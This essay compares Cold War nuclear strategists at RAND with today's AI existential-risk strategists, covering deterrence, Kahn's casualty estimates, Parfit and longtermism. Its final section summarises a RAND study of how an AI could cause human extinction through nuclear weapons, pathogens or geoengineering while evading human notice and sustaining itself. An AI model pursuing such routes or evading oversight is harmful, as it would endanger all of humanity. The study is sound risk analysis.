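# Comparisons between AI existential-risk strategists and Cold War nuclear defense intellectuals

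## The two groups and three ways of comparing them

During the Cold War, a small number of American civilians studied nuclear war professionally. They worked on which weapons the United States should buy, where to put them, what threats would keep the Soviet Union from attacking, and what to do if the threats failed. Most of them worked at or near the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, and writers now call them defense intellectuals. Since about 2000, another loose group of people has worked on how to prevent or survive a catastrophe caused by advanced artificial intelligence. They have no settled name, so this report calls them "AI risk strategists".

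Several kinds of people compare the two groups, and they often mean different things by it. Explicit comparisons of the two groups are scattered and much rarer than comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons.

### The defense intellectuals

RAND began because Henry "Hap" Arnold, who led the US Army Air Forces in the Second World War, worried about losing his scientists. According to American Heritage's *Scientists At War*, he expected them to return to universities and industry after the war. In the autumn of 1945 he pledged $10 million of leftover research money to a group of civilians inside the Douglas Aircraft Company. INFORMS's *RAND Corporation* dates the contract to December 1945 and the group's incorporation as a separate nonprofit to May 14, 1948. The Ford Foundation helped RAND separate by giving it an interest-free loan and guaranteeing a bank loan, which gave it $1 million to operate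 with, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*. RAND's *Our History* says the staff wanted "a science of war."

Their working conditions were unusual. RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), an anniversary volume of essays mostly by the institute's own researchers, recalls that analysts had ready access to Air Force decision-makers and still chose most of their own subjects. (It's a house history, so some of the self-praise needs discounting.)

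The early staff were mainly mathematicians, physicists and engineers. John Williams, who ran the mathematics division, also wanted economists and social scientists because he was keen on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses. In its most famous puzzle, the prisoner's dilemma, which two RAND researchers devised in 1950, police question two accomplices separately. In the version in Puckett's *RAND Narratology*, both serve one year if both keep quiet and two years if both talk; if only one talks, he goes free and the other serves three. Each prisoner does better by talking, whatever the other does, so both talk and end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. If "talk" is replaced with "build more bombs", the puzzle becomes a model of an arms race. But to apply it to real governments, somebody has to fill in the payoffs, and Williams thought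 that job needed people who studied what nations value.

Bernard Brodie was one of RAND's hires for its new social science division. In August 1945 he was a 35-year-old naval theorist at Yale, and within days of Hiroshima he turned from sea power to the atomic bomb. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* (2013) reprints part of the resulting essay, in which he argued that the purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and must now be to avert them. This is the idea of deterrence, which a U.S. Naval Institute article (1964) defines as discouraging the other side from military action by posing the prospect that it would lose more than it gained. Brodie saw early that retaliation need not be certain for the threat to work. A good chance of it is enough, or even a belief that there is a good chance, because, as he wrote, "the prediction is more important than the fact."

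In December 1951 Brodie joined three RAND colleagues in a secret study of what the hydrogen bomb would do. According to American Heritage, they drew circles for the radius of blast and heat and laid them over maps. They estimated that fifty-five bombs of twenty megatons each would destroy the fifty largest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people. If the bombs were instead aimed at industry, sparing as many civilians as possible, ten or eleven million would still die. One of the four, the missile engineer Jim Lipp, dropped out after three weeks because he couldn't bear the work. Brodie concluded that a nuclear exchange of this kind would be national suicide. Even so, he and the two others who finished the study agreed, with hardly any discussion, that the United States had to build the bomb before the Russians did.

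If deterrence rests on the threat to hit back, it depends on whether the means of hitting back would survive an attack. Albert Wohlstetter came to this problem after the Air Force asked RAND in 1951 where to base its bombers overseas. Air Force planners assumed they would have enough warning to get the bombers off the ground before Soviet bombs arrived. Wohlstetter's team asked what would be left after a surprise attack, and were alarmed enough by the answer to recommend moving bombers back to the United States and hardening the bases. They wanted a second-strike force, which Wohlstetter later defined, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, as "the ability to strike back even after a well coordinated surprise attack."

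The bases study is also the standard example of systems analysis, RAND's signature method. An analyst lists the alternative courses of action and compares their expected costs, benefits and risks over the life of the whole system, which for a bomber includes its tankers, crews and repairs. RAND had more influence through this method than through game theory. Puckett quotes the historian Robert Leonard's judgment that little of the game theory was used in the large studies that influenced the Air Force. When Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in 1961, he hired RAND's economists and analysts to apply systems analysis across the Pentagon.

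Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, took the argument to the public. Most commentators believed that once both sides had the bomb, neither would dare attack. Wohlstetter replied that a retaliating force has to clear six hurdles in a row. It must

1. operate safely and affordably in peacetime,
2. survive the attack,
3. receive the order to retaliate,
4. reach enemy territory with enough fuel,
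5. get through the air defenses, and
6. destroy its target in spite of shelters or evacuation.

A journalist had supposed that ten old American bombers, each carrying a hydrogen bomb, would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter estimated that one of those bombers, even if dispersed and in a strong shelter, had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who spent 1958–59 at RAND according to Darwin College, worked on a different danger, that two sides who both want peace might fight anyway. *Strategy as Intellectual History* (Isaac, 2018) retells his example of a homeowner who hears a noise, takes her gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that he leave quietly. But the burglar may think she is about to shoot, which gives him a reason to shoot first. She knows he may think so, which gives her a reason to shoot first,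 and the reasoning continues without end. Second-strike forces reduce this danger because a side that can absorb an attack and still answer it has less reason to fire early. Schelling shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics for this kind of work.

Herman Kahn asked what would happen if deterrence failed. He was a physicist who had studied at UCLA and Caltech. At RAND he led a study of civil defense, which covers shelters and other ways to keep a population alive. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) argued that preparation would affect how many people died, and that the difference was worth planning for. In *Scientific American*, the mathematician James Newman called the book "a moral tract on mass murder," a line that the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* quotes at more length. Stanley Kubrick drew on the book for *Dr. Strangelove*. Kahn left RAND in 1961 to found the Hudson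 Institute.

Kahn is the defense intellectual most people remember, so a comparison between AI risk strategists and "RAND" can turn out to be a comparison with Kahn alone. Not all of his colleagues admired him, and Wohlstetter told him to burn a draft of *On Thermonuclear War*. A parallel with Kahn's shelter proposals or jokes needs further evidence before it extends to Brodie, who looked at similar casualty figures and called the result suicide.

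### The AI risk strategists

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. He came to fear that an AI able to improve itself would soon become a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and that it would by default be misaligned, meaning that it would pursue aims its makers never intended. He then spent years writing the Sequences, a long series of essays about how to reason. *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, a page on the forum LessWrong, speculates that he wrote them because people tended to hear the idea as religion, so he first had to teach them how to reason. The rationalist community, centered on the San Francisco Bay Area, grew around the essays and the forum.

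Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the subject an academic one. He popularized the term existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the worry to a much larger public. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, later supplied much of the field's money and many of its recruits.

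The field is now far more mixed than that history suggests. Some of its members work at the laboratories that build the most advanced systems. Others work at policy institutes, including RAND. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on how a race between the United States and China toward human-level AI could affect the nuclear balance. Still others campaign for governments to halt the development of advanced AI. The field's members don't agree on what to call themselves. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* recounts how the coalition replaced "AI safety" with "AI alignment" after outsiders adopted the first name, and how outsiders then adopted the second too, leaving "doomers," a term coined by opponents, as the only label everyone understood.

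The AI strategists disagree more about policy than about their name. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally, and think the only sane policy is to stop. Most of the laboratories' safety staff think careful people should be among those building AI. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper quoted by the LessWrong commenter Mr Beastly, dismisses a moratorium as "aspirational, but not a viable plan" and predicts that states will instead restrain each other by threatening sabotage. Mr Beastly wonders why the peaceful option is considered the unrealistic one. Others would let development continue with checks. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military* describes one such proposal, whose co-authors include RAND's president, Jason Matheny. They want governments to be able to evaluate a model's dangers before its release, because nobody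 can recall a model once its inner workings are public. MINT Lab contrasts this with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the "race" with China is largely a Western story, but one that could come true if people use it to excuse shortcuts on safety.

Brodie and his colleagues decided whether to build the hydrogen bomb almost without discussion, while AI risk strategists argue most about whether to build AI. The criticism that "they" accept the technology as inevitable and argue only about how to manage it therefore fits only some of them.

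### Three claims that people run together

"This is just like the nuclear strategists" can mean that AI is like the bomb, that AI risk strategists are like the nuclear strategists, or that AI risk strategists took their ideas and methods from the nuclear strategists. Any of these claims could be true while the other two are false, and each needs different evidence.

Whether AI is like the bomb depends on facts about the two technologies, such as how fast the harm comes, how many people can make them, and whether an outsider can count them. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's center for international security (CISAC), objects that the comparison borrows an early Cold War picture of sudden, total destruction. It proposes nuclear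 winter as a better match because the worst harm comes later and indirectly. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also criticizes the parallel. It rejects locking down AI development, but says rivals could share safety technology as Americans and Soviets shared expertise on restricting access to nuclear weapons. These comparisons don't show what the experts are like, since people as different as physicists, generals and bishops all had to deal with the same bomb.

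The claim that the experts are alike needs evidence about what they published, how they talked, who paid them, and what they did when they turned out to be wrong. Carol Cohn's 1987 critique dealt with how defense intellectuals talked, and IGCC (2025), a University of California institute, has revisited it. The claim also needs a control group, and I suspect most casual versions fail because they lack one. Private jargon and faith in arithmetic are also found among actuaries and epidemiologists. If a trait is common to experts in general, finding it in both groups is no reason to compare AI strategists with RAND in particular.

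A claim of inheritance needs evidence from citations, careers, institutions or money, because resemblance alone can't establish it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from IAPS, a policy institute that studies advanced AI, separates the question of whether an American superintelligence would disempower China from the question of whether China believes it would. Brodie made nearly the same point in 1946, but this is weak evidence of inheritance because anyone who thinks hard about threats will eventually reach it. RAND's work on AI strategy is better evidence because the institution is the same. It is less clear how much RAND has kept besides the name, since it describes the difference between its present organization and that of 1948, when the Air Force was its only client, as "substantial and dramatic."

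### Who draws the comparison, and why

Some critics use the defense intellectuals as a standard that today's experts fail to meet. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) credits the first Cold War risk analyses with establishing accepted limits on the danger from nuclear systems, and complains that governments have agreed on no such limits for AI. A commentator in the NonZero Newsletter writes that the atomic age produced creative and even enlightened thinking about security, and that the age of AI has so far produced roughly the opposite. The commentator is criticizing officials, defense contractors and media figures, though, so the complaint applies to AI risk strategists only if they belong in the same group.

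Insiders use the history as a warning. *Narratives as catalysts of catastrophic trajectories*, a LessWrong post, argues that Americans told themselves a story in which nuclear weapons were essential, that only the Cuban missile crisis changed it, and that AI may not offer a similar near miss to learn from. (The post says this change led to START I in 1972, but the 1972 agreement was SALT I. START I came in 1991.) The argument is mostly about arms races, and it applies to the experts only to the extent that they wrote the story.

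Finally, strategists look to the Cold War for a model. Allison (2024), in *National Insecurity of AI*, advises readers to study how scientists and strategists managed nuclear weapons. The paper that Mr Beastly quotes asks planners for superintelligence to think about the unthinkable as Kahn did. Neither settles which strategist to copy, and the Cold War strategists disagreed with one another. Hoover Institution's *AI and Global Security* (2026) notes that academic theorists never accepted Henry Kissinger's theory of limited nuclear war, although NATO built its plans around it. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the search for any model, arguing that conventional strategic frameworks cannot contain an AI that exceeds human ability.

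### What a sound analogy needs

All of these people are arguing from analogy, and a sound argument of that kind has three parts:

1. **Shared feature.** Both groups have some feature F.
2. **Relevance.** In the earlier group, F helped to bring about some further feature G.
3. **Inferred feature.** So the later group probably has G too, or will come to have it.

The second step is harder. Suppose somebody argues that AI risk strategists must be growing callous because they deal with imagined deaths every day, as the defense intellectuals did. To show that calculating deaths made the defense intellectuals callous, you'd want to see the same people change as they went on doing it. The examples from RAND are suggestive, but they involve different people. In 1952 Lipp left the hydrogen bomb study after finding that even a favorable case in Europe would kill nearly two million people. Seven years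 later, *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (Wohlstetter and Rowen, 1959) gave ten million Russian dead as an example of "small damage," though Wohlstetter and Rowen were describing a view of deterrence in order to question it.

A better case starts from the lack of a track record. Cold War analysts had no thermonuclear war to study, just as AI strategists have no superintelligence to study, so their estimates depend mostly on assumptions that few results can correct. Wohlstetter's colleagues were able to check early claims about missiles, and found that the estimated cost of one had risen from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957. They could catch that error because somebody had eventually built the missile. Nobody could check estimates of how a nuclear war would go in this way, so it seems fair to infer that estimates of an AI catastrophe deserve similar distrust.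 We can't tell from this whether those estimates are too high or too low. The argument also weakens to the extent that researchers can learn about future AI systems by testing present ones, since Kahn could not test his estimates on a smaller thermonuclear war.

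## Survivable catastrophe and extinction in Kahn and in longtermism

As part of his case for civil defense, Kahn published estimates in *On Thermonuclear War* of what a thermonuclear war would do, though none had ever been fought. Philosophers later compared nuclear wars of different sizes, and their comparison became a central argument for longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, largely because so many people may live in it. Critics accuse both Kahn and the longtermists of making enormous numbers of deaths look small, but the two arguments are nearly opposite.

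### Kahn's case for preparing

By the late 1950s many Americans believed that a nuclear war would kill everyone. Nevil Shute's best-selling novel *On the Beach* had dramatized the idea, as the Hoover Institution recalls in a note on Kahn's book, and Kahn answered that "disasters come in very different sizes." His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A thermonuclear war could happen even if both sides try to avoid it.
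2. Such wars could differ greatly in how many people they killed.
3. The survivors could rebuild, and would do so sooner after a smaller war.
4. Most survivors would have lives worth living.
5. Shelters, evacuation plans and stockpiles would reduce the deaths and speed up the rebuilding.
6. So a country should pay for them, even though the war would be a catastrophe in any case.

Kahn put numbers on the differences in a table of American losses, which he called "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States":

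| Dead | Years of economic recuperation |
|---|---|
| 2,000,000 | 1 |
| 5,000,000 | 2 |
| 10,000,000 | 5 |
| 20,000,000 | 10 |
| 40,000,000 | 20 |
| 80,000,000 | 50 |
| 160,000,000 | 100 |

Beneath it he asked, "Will the survivors envy the dead?"

The United States had about 180 million people in 1960, so the table runs from about one American in a hundred to nearly nine in ten. The round numbers look more like illustrations than like the output of a calculation. What Kahn took from them was a point about the gaps between the rows. If neglect turned a war with 40 million dead into one with 80 million dead, he wrote, the country would have suffered a second disaster almost as bad as the first. If a few billion dollars could reduce 40 million to 20 million, the money would be very well spent. He complained that audiences who heard a planner say "20 million instead of 40 million" went away believing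 that the planner had said "only 20 million." John Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, a collection of extracts, notes Kahn's view that the public of the early 1950s could hardly tell 2 million war deaths from 100 million, and that by the end of the decade it could. (This Wohlstetter is a trustee of Kahn's Hudson Institute. Albert Wohlstetter led the study of bomber bases.)

The years in the right-hand column rest on Kahn's theory of recovery. He divided the United States into an "A country," the fifty to one hundred largest urban areas, and a "B country" of smaller towns and farmland. He argued that the cities depended on the B country, which could survive without them and rebuild them in about ten years. His precedent was the Soviet recovery from the Second World War. According to John Wohlstetter, Kahn pointed out that the Germans had occupied an area with about 40 percent of the Soviet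 population and industry, and that the country had lost a third of its wealth but rebuilt within six years. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet government had years to move factories east and never stopped governing, while a nuclear attack could do its damage within hours.

Kahn knew that people who survived the explosions would also have to get through the fallout, patch up essential services, keep the economy going, rebuild it, and cope with illness and genetic damage for generations. In the RAND paper *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, Kahn (1960) treated genetic damage, postwar medicine and long-term recuperation as risks that a government would weigh before going to war. In the book, he estimated that about 4 percent of children were already born with serious defects, and argued that people could live with a war that added another percentage point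 or so. He therefore answered "no" to his question about whether the survivors would envy the dead. He claimed that objective studies showed most survivors and their descendants could still have normal and happy lives.

President Kennedy told Americans the opposite in 1963. In his address on the test ban treaty, excerpted in Atomic Archive's *Effects of Nuclear War*, he quoted Khrushchev's warning that "the survivors would envy the dead." Neither man had much evidence, and the more careful official work that followed supports Kahn only in part. In 1979 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded, in a passage reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, that a surviving nation would be far weaker than the sum of its remaining assets and skilled people would suggest. This is a problem for Kahn, who more or less added up what remained to show that the B country could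 rebuild the A country. But the chapter on a large Soviet attack, also at Atomic Archive, says that even a few million people could sustain a fairly modern economy in favorable circumstances. It says recovery would depend on whether the survivors could organize themselves, and nobody knows how to estimate that.

Kahn himself raised a second difficulty, because he wanted civil defense to make threats credible as well as to serve as insurance. In a 1960 magazine extract, he argued that a country unable to bear retaliation could not credibly threaten war over an ally. It would in effect have signed a nonaggression treaty with the Soviet Union, with almost 200 million American hostages to guarantee it. But if shelters make threats more believable, they might also make leaders readier to issue them. If shelters halved the deaths in a war from 40 million to 20 million but more than doubled the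 chance of war, the expected number of deaths would rise. Kahn thought that credible threats would make war less likely. If he was right, shelters would reduce both the chance of war and the deaths in one. The table can't show whether shelters make war more or less likely, because it only compares outcomes once a war has happened.

### Newman's attack and Kahn's answer

James Newman, the mathematician who called the book a tract on mass murder, also claimed to doubt that its author existed. "No one could write like this," he wrote in his review, as quoted in the Washington Examiner. "No one could think like this." Kahn, who weighed about 300 pounds, said he responded by gaining ten more.

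He also wrote a serious reply, but Dennis Flanagan, the editor of *Scientific American*, turned it down, saying that it would be more profitable to think about the thinkable. Kahn built his next book around the phrase. In an extract from that book, *In Defense of Thinking*, Kahn (1962) complained that most critics had asked whether anyone should write such a book, rather than whether his views were correct. He compared them to kings who punished messengers for bad news, which "did not change the news; it simply slowed up its delivery."

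The best objection Kahn reports came from someone who asked him to imagine a parent in a burning building who can save only one of two children. The parent will decide on the spot. Agonizing over the choice beforehand would change nothing, and doing so in front of the children would be cruel. Kahn replied that a nation's case is different because what it can do in an emergency depends on what it has prepared. This seems right, and it answers the charge that the subject is too horrible for arithmetic. If 20 million lives depend on a shelter program, someone who refuses to count them is still making a choice about them.

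It doesn't fully answer Newman's review, which accused Kahn of explaining how to justify mass murder. A reader can accept every row of the table and still worry about this, because Kahn wanted the United States to be able to fight and survive a nuclear war partly so that it could threaten to start one. He estimated deaths both to help prevent them and to work out how many would be acceptable under a policy, and the second purpose is harder to defend.

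### Parfit's three outcomes

Kahn's worst row, 160 million dead, came to about 5 percent of the people then alive in the world. The British philosopher Derek Parfit started near the other end. On the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he asked readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills 100 percent.

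Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and he asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

Parfit's reason was how much history could still be ahead. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years. If 1 percent of humanity survives, its descendants may live through nearly all of that future history, while extinction would prevent all of it. Parfit thought this argument should persuade two quite different groups. People who want as much happiness as possible should accept it because most of the happiness there could ever be lies in the future.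 It should also persuade people who care about science, art and moral progress, since the greatest achievements in those areas may be still to come.

Kahn died in 1983, so he never answered Parfit, but he had come close to the same comparison. In 1962 he listed several questions, including whether people would argue that it is all right to risk half a billion or a billion lives "but not three billion," which was roughly the world's population at the time. He left the question open and went back to defending the practice of asking such questions.

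Nick Bostrom built a research program on Parfit's comparison. In a 2002 paper, he sorted disasters by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He called a disaster "endurable" if it affects everyone but leaves recovery possible. Both world wars and the Black Death were endurable. He wrote that, for humanity as a whole, even the worst of them were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life."

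Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) quoted Parfit's three outcomes and added numbers. If the Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, there will be about 10<sup>16</sup> more lives of ordinary length. A policy that lowers the chance of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>−8</sup>) would therefore save a hundred million lives in expectation. Bostrom concluded, as a rule of thumb, that people acting for the good of humanity should above all try to raise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

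Kahn and Bostrom were both arguing against people who treated all great disasters as alike. Kahn's audience expected extinction, and he told them that there would be survivors and that it mattered how many. He said little about extinction except that it was unlikely, and he opposed anything that would make it more likely, such as a doomsday machine. Bostrom argued that there might be no survivors, which his audience did not expect, and that this would be different in kind from any other disaster. Kahn's argument is a reason to build shelters, while Bostrom's is a reason to look first for whatever could kill the people in them.

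### What the chance of recovery does to the sum

Parfit's conclusion depends on the premise that the surviving 1 percent would recover, which he mostly left implicit.

Suppose that 8 billion people are alive and that, if all goes well, 800 billion more will live in the future. Count every life equally. A war that kills 99 percent kills 7.92 billion people and leaves 80 million. Let *r* be the chance that those 80 million recover and that the 800 billion future people then exist after all. If the survivors fail to recover, assume that the whole future is lost. In billions of lives, the two steps cost:

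- from peace to 99 percent dead: 7.92 + (1 − *r*) × 800
- from 99 to 100 percent dead: 0.08 + *r* × 800

| Chance of recovery | Peace to 99% (billions) | 99% to 100% (billions) | Second step divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.92 | 800.08 | 101 |
| 99% | 15.92 | 792.08 | 50 |
| 90% | 87.92 | 720.08 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 407.92 | 400.08 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 727.92 | 80.08 | 0.11 |

If humanity is certain to recover from a war that kills 99 percent of people, Parfit is right that the step from that war to extinction is worse than the step from peace to the war, by a factor of about a hundred. A 1 percent chance that humanity doesn't recover cuts that factor in half. If the chance of recovery is 50 percent, the two steps are nearly equal, and if it is lower, most people are right that the step from peace to war is worse.

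Assuming a future larger than 800 billion lives mostly wouldn't restore the gap. As the future grows, the deaths in the war itself stop mattering to the comparison, and the ratio approaches *r* / (1 − *r*), the odds of recovery. With Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives and certain recovery, the last step is more than a million times as bad as the first. With a 90 percent chance of recovery, it is about nine times as bad, and an even larger future would not raise the ratio above nine. The odds of recovery therefore matter much more to Parfit's comparison than the size of the future, which gets most of the attention in debates about longtermism.

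This brings longtermists closer to Kahn than the difference in direction suggests. In the example, raising the chance of recovery by one percentage point is worth 8 billion lives, as many as are alive today. A longtermist with any doubt about recovery therefore has a strong reason to care about food stocks, seed banks and surviving government, the sort of thing Kahn wanted to fund. Some longtermists do work on recovery and survival. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, for example, studies how to feed people if smoke or ash blocks the sun. William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that humanity would probably recover even after losing 99 percent of its people, though he worries that it may already have burned the coal it would need to industrialize again.

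Kahn's and Parfit's arguments thus both depend on an estimate of what survivors can do, which nobody can check. Kahn's short rebuilding times and Parfit's large gap between near-extinction and extinction both require optimism about recovery.

### Schell and the unborn

Jonathan Schell set extinction apart from lesser catastrophes before longtermists did, in a book published two years before Parfit's. Schell, a writer for *The New Yorker*, opposed nearly everything Kahn stood for, and campaigners in the Nuclear Freeze movement took up his book, *The Fate of the Earth* (Schell, 1982). In it, he noted that some analysts denied that a nuclear war would destroy even the countries it struck. If they were right, he wrote, nuclear weapons would be no different in kind from other weapons, and most of the problem "would melt away."

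Schell asked readers to picture two catastrophes. In the first, a nuclear war kills billions of people, but a few million survive on a habitable planet and may repopulate it. In the second, somebody releases a substance that sterilizes everyone but does no other harm, so the species ends without anyone dying early. These cases separate two losses that Parfit's third outcome combines, the deaths of the living and the loss of everyone who would have been born later. Schell called the second loss "in a sense even huger" than the first.

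Schell's reasons differed from Bostrom's. He didn't add up future happiness, and he was openly puzzled about how to think of people who don't exist. He asked "Where are they?" and wondered what crime it would be to prevent them, and against whom. His own answer drew on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote of a "common world" of institutions, works and knowledge that each generation enters at birth and leaves at death. Extinction destroys that world, and with it the point of much that living people do. Someone can accept this without believing that an additional happy person makes the universe better. A common objection to longtermism, that merely possible people have no claim on anyone, therefore doesn't defeat Schell's argument.

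Schell's argument was weaker when he did turn to arithmetic. He conceded that extinction might be unlikely even in a full-scale war. But he argued that the stake is infinite and that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity," so people must act as though they knew that a nuclear war would end the species. Taken literally, this leaves no reason to prefer a 1 percent risk to a 10 percent risk, because both carry an infinite expected loss. It also undermines the case for disarmament. Schell insisted that no one can erase the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, so some risk would remain even after all of them were dismantled, and by his reasoning that risk would be just as bad. Bostrom's large but finite numbers avoid this problem.

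Kahn had objected to this kind of argument twenty years earlier. He wrote that people who believe the present system must end in annihilation want a choice "between a risk and the certainty of disaster," because then they "need no longer hesitate." This is a fair criticism of Schell's appeal to infinity, though Schell could have answered that Kahn gave the risk of extinction no special weight.

### Does the arithmetic make suffering look small?

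Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, thinks this reasoning is dangerous. In 2021 essays for *Current Affairs* and *Aeon*, Torres argued that longtermists treat any disaster short of extinction as minor. Torres's evidence includes the line about ripples and another in which Bostrom described a recoverable collapse of civilization as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind." Torres concludes that a longtermist may care little about climate change that kills many millions of poor people if it is unlikely to kill everyone, and that somebody who believes trillions of lives are at stake may feel entitled to do terrible things to protect them.

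In *The Toxic Ideology of Longtermism* (2023), Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School, argues that longtermists judge the world as if from outside it, and that this hides the political and economic arrangements that make people suffer now. She objects to this standpoint more than to the numbers. On her view, a better estimate of future lives would not help, because anyone adding up lives from that standpoint has already failed to see what is wrong.

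The charge resembles Newman's, and the first longtermist reply resembles Kahn's. It holds that calling one disaster much worse than another does not imply that the other is small. Parfit wrote that a war killing 99 percent of people would be worse than peace, just as Kahn denied having said "only 20 million." The reply is logically correct, but it is less reassuring in practice because people give money and attention to whatever they rank first.

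The example with 800 billion future lives makes Torres's worry precise. If recovery is certain, preventing a war that would kill 99 percent of humanity saves 7.92 billion lives, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 8.08 billion in expectation. So someone who could do only one of these should let the war happen. That advice is appalling, and it follows from the premises, but only if recovery is certain. If the chance of recovery is 90 percent, preventing the war saves about 88 billion lives in expectation, more than ten times as many as the cut in extinction risk. The arithmetic therefore makes mass death look small mainly to people who are very sure that survivors would rebuild.

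Longtermists reply that their reasoning does not justify harmful acts, because they accept limits on what anyone may do for a good cause. MacAskill writes that it is wrong to do serious harm for the sake of better consequences, and Bostrom called his own principle a rule of thumb with no absolute validity. These are real commitments, but they come from outside the calculation of consequences, so readers can judge whether they would hold under pressure only by looking at the people who made them.

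Many AI risk strategists don't need to appeal to the far future, and this is their most important reply to critics of longtermism such as Torres and Crary. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2022 that anyone who thinks AI may kill everybody within a few decades has reason enough to worry, because it would kill them and their children. In 2023, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley used ordinary cost-benefit analysis to argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if they count only the citizens now alive. Critics can still object that a strategist who argues this way has the probabilities wrong, but Torres's and Crary's criticisms mostly don't apply, because they target longtermism, which overlaps only partly with the field of AI risk.

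### What other people think

Parfit predicted that most people would disagree with him. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, tested this with about 2,500 participants from Britain and the United States. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the difference between the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

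Only about 23 percent did so when the researchers asked the plain question. Variations on it raised the figure:

| Version of the question | Share finding extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Plain | 23% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% |
| Participants read about the long-term consequences | 50% |
| Survivors would go on to a utopian future | 77% |

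The sterilization version is nearly the same as Schell's thought experiment, and the result was about what he would have hoped for. When the scenario killed no living people, twice as many participants noticed the loss of future generations. The researchers concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and don't think about what comes later.

Doubts about recovery may also help explain the low figure. As the calculation above shows, someone who gives the surviving 20 percent a poor chance of rebuilding should choose the first difference, even if they care a great deal about the future. But the version that spelled out the long-term consequences told participants that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe, and half of them still didn't find extinction uniquely bad. Doubts about recovery therefore can't fully explain the figure, and around half of ordinary people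 seem to reject Parfit's ranking even when given his premises. This doesn't refute Parfit, but a strategist who rests the case for AI safety on future generations is relying on a view that many people won't accept.

### RAND asks whether AI could kill everyone

If extinction belongs in a class of its own, it matters whether AI could cause extinction or only a survivable catastrophe. In 2025 RAND, Kahn's former employer, examined this question in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Vermeer summarized the report in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* for Scientific American, which had also printed Newman's review.

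The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to prove it wrong. The researchers set aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone and asked whether it could succeed. Collapse of civilization didn't count. They examined three routes:

- **Nuclear war.** They judged extinction unlikely even if an AI set off every warhead in the world. People are too numerous and too widely scattered, the fires would put up less soot than the asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the farmland.
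- **Engineered disease.** They could not rule this out. But a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people, so an AI would need some way of finishing off scattered groups of survivors.
- **Geoengineering.** An AI that controlled enough chemical plants could produce long-lived gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does, until no habitable place remained. The team took this seriously as a true extinction threat, because there would be nowhere for survivors to go.

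The RAND team reasoned through scenarios with help from specialists and didn't play them out, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes the work as wargames and simulations. The researchers concluded that every route to extinction would require an AI to do four things: aim at extinction, gain control of the relevant physical systems, get humans to help it or at least not notice, and keep itself running after human society had collapsed. They thought extinction by accident was very unlikely, but that someone could build an AI that met all four conditions. Vermeer recommended AI safety research and measures that would be sensible anyway, such as smaller nuclear arsenals and better disease monitoring.

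In one respect this is Kahn's argument again. The RAND team took a disaster that people speak of as total, counted who would be left, and found that killing everyone is hard. (In another respect it isn't, since Kahn went on to ask how the survivors would live, and Vermeer and his colleagues stopped at whether there would be any.)

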